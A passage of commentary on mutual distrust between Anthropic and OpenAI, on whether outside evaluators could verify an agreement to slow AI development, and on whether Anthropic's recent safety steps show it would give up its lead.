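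Anthropic also has reasons for its distrust. OpenAI had hidden its exit agreements from the public and, by several accounts, gave its superalignment team far less computing power than it had promised. Zarkesh accepts that the suspicion comes from past events, though he now thinks he was too prejudiced against Altman. The two companies don't need to like each other to agree to slow down. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms-control treaties while assuming the worst of each other, because each could check much of what the other did. Outside evaluators could do similar checks on the companies, although Zarkesh expects that some judgement calls would still require trust.

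How much Anthropic deserves the benefit of the doubt depends on whether it ever gives up part of its lead for safety. At the start of December, there was some recent evidence in its favour. Zvi, in *AI #197*, notes that Amodei's second essay on pacing the frontier described steps the company had taken without waiting for others. Zarkesh gives the company a great deal of credit for admitting outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. A company determined to stay ahead no matter what would not have done this. But a company gives up little by delaying while its competitors are also under pressure to slow down, and Anthropic has yet to show that it would keep waiting if one of them were about to overtake it.
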